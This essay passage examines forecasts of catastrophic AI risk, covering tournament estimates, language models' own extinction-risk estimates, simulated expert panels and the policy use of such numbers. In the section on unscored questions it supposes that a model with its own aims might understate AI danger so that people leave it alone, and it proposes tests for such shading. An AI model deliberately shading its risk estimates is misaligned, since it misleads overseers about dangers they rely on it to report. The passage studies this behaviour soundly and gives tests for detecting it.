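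The panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurs, will occur by 2031. Ord and colleagues recommend using smaller disasters to test the reasoning behind forecasts of larger ones. Someone who expects no catastrophe because they expect AI to cause no serious accidents for decades could be proved wrong about the accidents fairly soon.

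### Language models' estimates

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. The models' median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Their median was 5%, and most of their answers ranged from 0 to 70%. These estimates are not comparable with the tournament's because the question has no deadline and covers more than extinction.

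The models' agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right. They learned from much the same text, including published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging 241 models reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.1 independent ones. Kauk thinks the answer probably reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies trained the models to respond.

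The typical estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to about 13% among the most expensive. More capable models may assess the danger more accurately, or they may have been trained on more of the literature that warns about it. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the models' ranges.

Other studies compare models with experts on less extreme risks. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and then revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used this method with five simulated experts, each a language model playing a role such as "malware reverse engineer". They asked how likely hackers were to succeed in developing malware with AI help, a question that an earlier study had put to two panels of human experts. The human panels differed by an average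 of 16.6 percentage points, and the panel based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them.

This is a good result for ordinary probabilities, but the estimates ran from roughly 30% to 80%, so it is weak evidence of how well the models judge one-in-a-thousand risks. The models did worse as conditions became less familiar. For the rise in sea level from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels' estimates were about half the human experts' median. For 2300, the two simulated panels' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. On cybersecurity questions with known answers, the simulated experts' ranges contained the correct answer in only 39–80% of cases.

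Simulated experts can make the same mistake even when they run on models from different companies. In a ransomware study that used two such panels, the briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from 30% of $550,000. Adding more simulated experts would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the reasoning, and the estimates recovered when they reworded the question.

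The original ransomware study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), also used simulated experts. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but according to the paper, the total risk may have come out systematically too low. As in the forecast about colds, small errors compound when factors are multiplied. If ten factors are each 6% too low, their product is 46% too low. Unlike the human experts' total, the simulated experts' total also did not rise consistently as the AI in the scenario became more capable.

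Specialists disagreed about this method at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Some objected that it was new and unproven, while others wanted to test it as a replacement for human experts because experts are scarce and expensive.

Metaculus's tool Autocast forecasts any question a user types in, including questions about the largest risks. On a livestream, Richard Hanania and Metaculus's director of product asked it whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Metaculus can check Autocast's other forecasts within months, but if this one is too low, people will find out only when it is too late to act.

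### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use probabilities of human extinction from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to derive the number from a well-tested theory, but none exists for AI. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts by combining physics with thousands of observed smaller impacts. The third is personal judgement, and the judgements in FRI's tournament differed more than a hundredfold between the upper quartile of AI experts and the lower quartile of superforecasters.

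They also argue that a government restricting what people can do is legitimate only if it gives reasons those people can examine, and "accurate forecasters think so" isn't such a reason. This objection applies at least as strongly to an AI system's probability estimate.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers, and because the log score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily that an unsure forecaster does best by reporting a number near the top of her range. The second reason seems weaker to me than it does to them, since that number is also the right one for many decisions. If a forecaster thinks the chance of an explosion is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%, she gets the best expected result under a proper score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. The company should use the same average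 to calculate its expected loss.

The usual reply is that people who refuse to estimate a probability still rely on one. If the company turns down the $50 million safeguard, it is acting as if the chance of an explosion were below 0.5%, even if nobody has estimated it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument about AI, using the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a comparison. NASA had to decide whether to launch, even though the engineers who warned against it had no large trials to draw on.

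That reply is right, but it doesn't make the available numbers better. It shows that the decision maker needs to judge whether the risk is above or below a threshold, which is often easier than estimating it. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that help across a wide range of possible risks, including a negligible one. A reader of their essay answered that the risk could also be high, so the policies should work in that case too. Where such policies exist, the dispute over numbers matters less. A ban on a type of research is harder to decide on, because it would sacrifice a lot if the risk is negligible and may be essential if it is not.

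Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that if the stakes are large enough, even a tiny probability would justify almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, but this answers the worry only for someone who already trusts those claims.

### Questions that nobody will score

Scoring gives forecasters no incentive to be honest about the risk of extinction. If humanity survives, the Brier penalty for a forecast f is f², so a forecast of zero scores best, and if humanity dies out, nobody is left to calculate the score. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking Metaculus comment that recommends this strategy. Forecasters don't seem to follow it completely. On a Metaculus question by the user will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, 142 forecasters arrived at 2%.

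The problem is harder with language models. A developer can train a model on thousands of resolved questions and reward it for accuracy, but can't do this for a question like whether humans will be extinct by 2100. The model may well answer both kinds of question in the same way, since it uses the same knowledge and habits for both. But it can also easily tell them apart, and on questions that won't be scored, other parts of its training may have more influence, such as training to sound calm or to avoid alarming claims about its developer's products. In the worst case, a model that had acquired its own aims could understate the danger from AI so that people would leave it alone.

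Kauk's results show no obvious sign that the models lowered their estimates. The models' median was higher than the AI researchers', and 88% of their answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. But nobody knows the true risk, so nobody can tell whether 10% is an honest estimate or a reduced one. Kauk also cautions that a model's output is not a belief.

Researchers could test for shading without knowing the right answer by asking a model the same questions about AI risk many times, telling it in a random half of cases that its forecast will be scored within a year and in the other half that it never will be. A consistent difference between the two halves would suggest shading. They could also compare the model's forecasts of AI accidents with its forecasts of equally rare industrial accidents, using questions that resolve soon. If it underestimated only the AI accidents,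 its forecasts of larger AI risks would deserve less trust. A model that recognised the experiment could pass both tests, so passing would offer only modest reassurance.

Until someone runs such tests, it would be unwise to rely on a company's own model to judge whether the company's AI is safe, much as people wouldn't rely only on a plant's builder to judge the risk of an explosion.

### Uses that need less trust

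Ranking risks is less demanding than measuring them. If a system puts every risk ten times too low, its ranking is still right. The tournament offers some evidence that this holds for people. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease, so part of the disagreement was about the general level of danger. Although the experts' estimate of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters', FRI reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. A ranking can be wrong if the system's error differs between risks, so ranking doesn't protect against a model that distorts only its answers about AI.

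Planners can also track how a model's estimate changes over time. Suppose the company asks the same model the same question every month and the estimate jumps from 0.1% to 0.4%. Both figures may be wrong, but the jump is a reason to find out what caused it. In a one-off version of this exercise, Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 ice-sheet observations made after the original sea-level study, and its medians fell by 11–28%. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the company needs to average several each month. When it switches to a new model, it also needs to keep the old one for comparison.

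The safest way to use an AI system's forecasts is to add reviews, never to cancel them. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 projects, ten of them dangerous, and her staff already inspect some. The system flags eight of the ten dangerous projects and 5% of the safe ones, so following up every flag takes about 58 extra reviews. The two dangerous projects it misses are no less likely to be found than before, provided she keeps her existing inspections. If she cancels inspections wherever the system rates a catastrophe "very unlikely", those two may go ahead uninspected.
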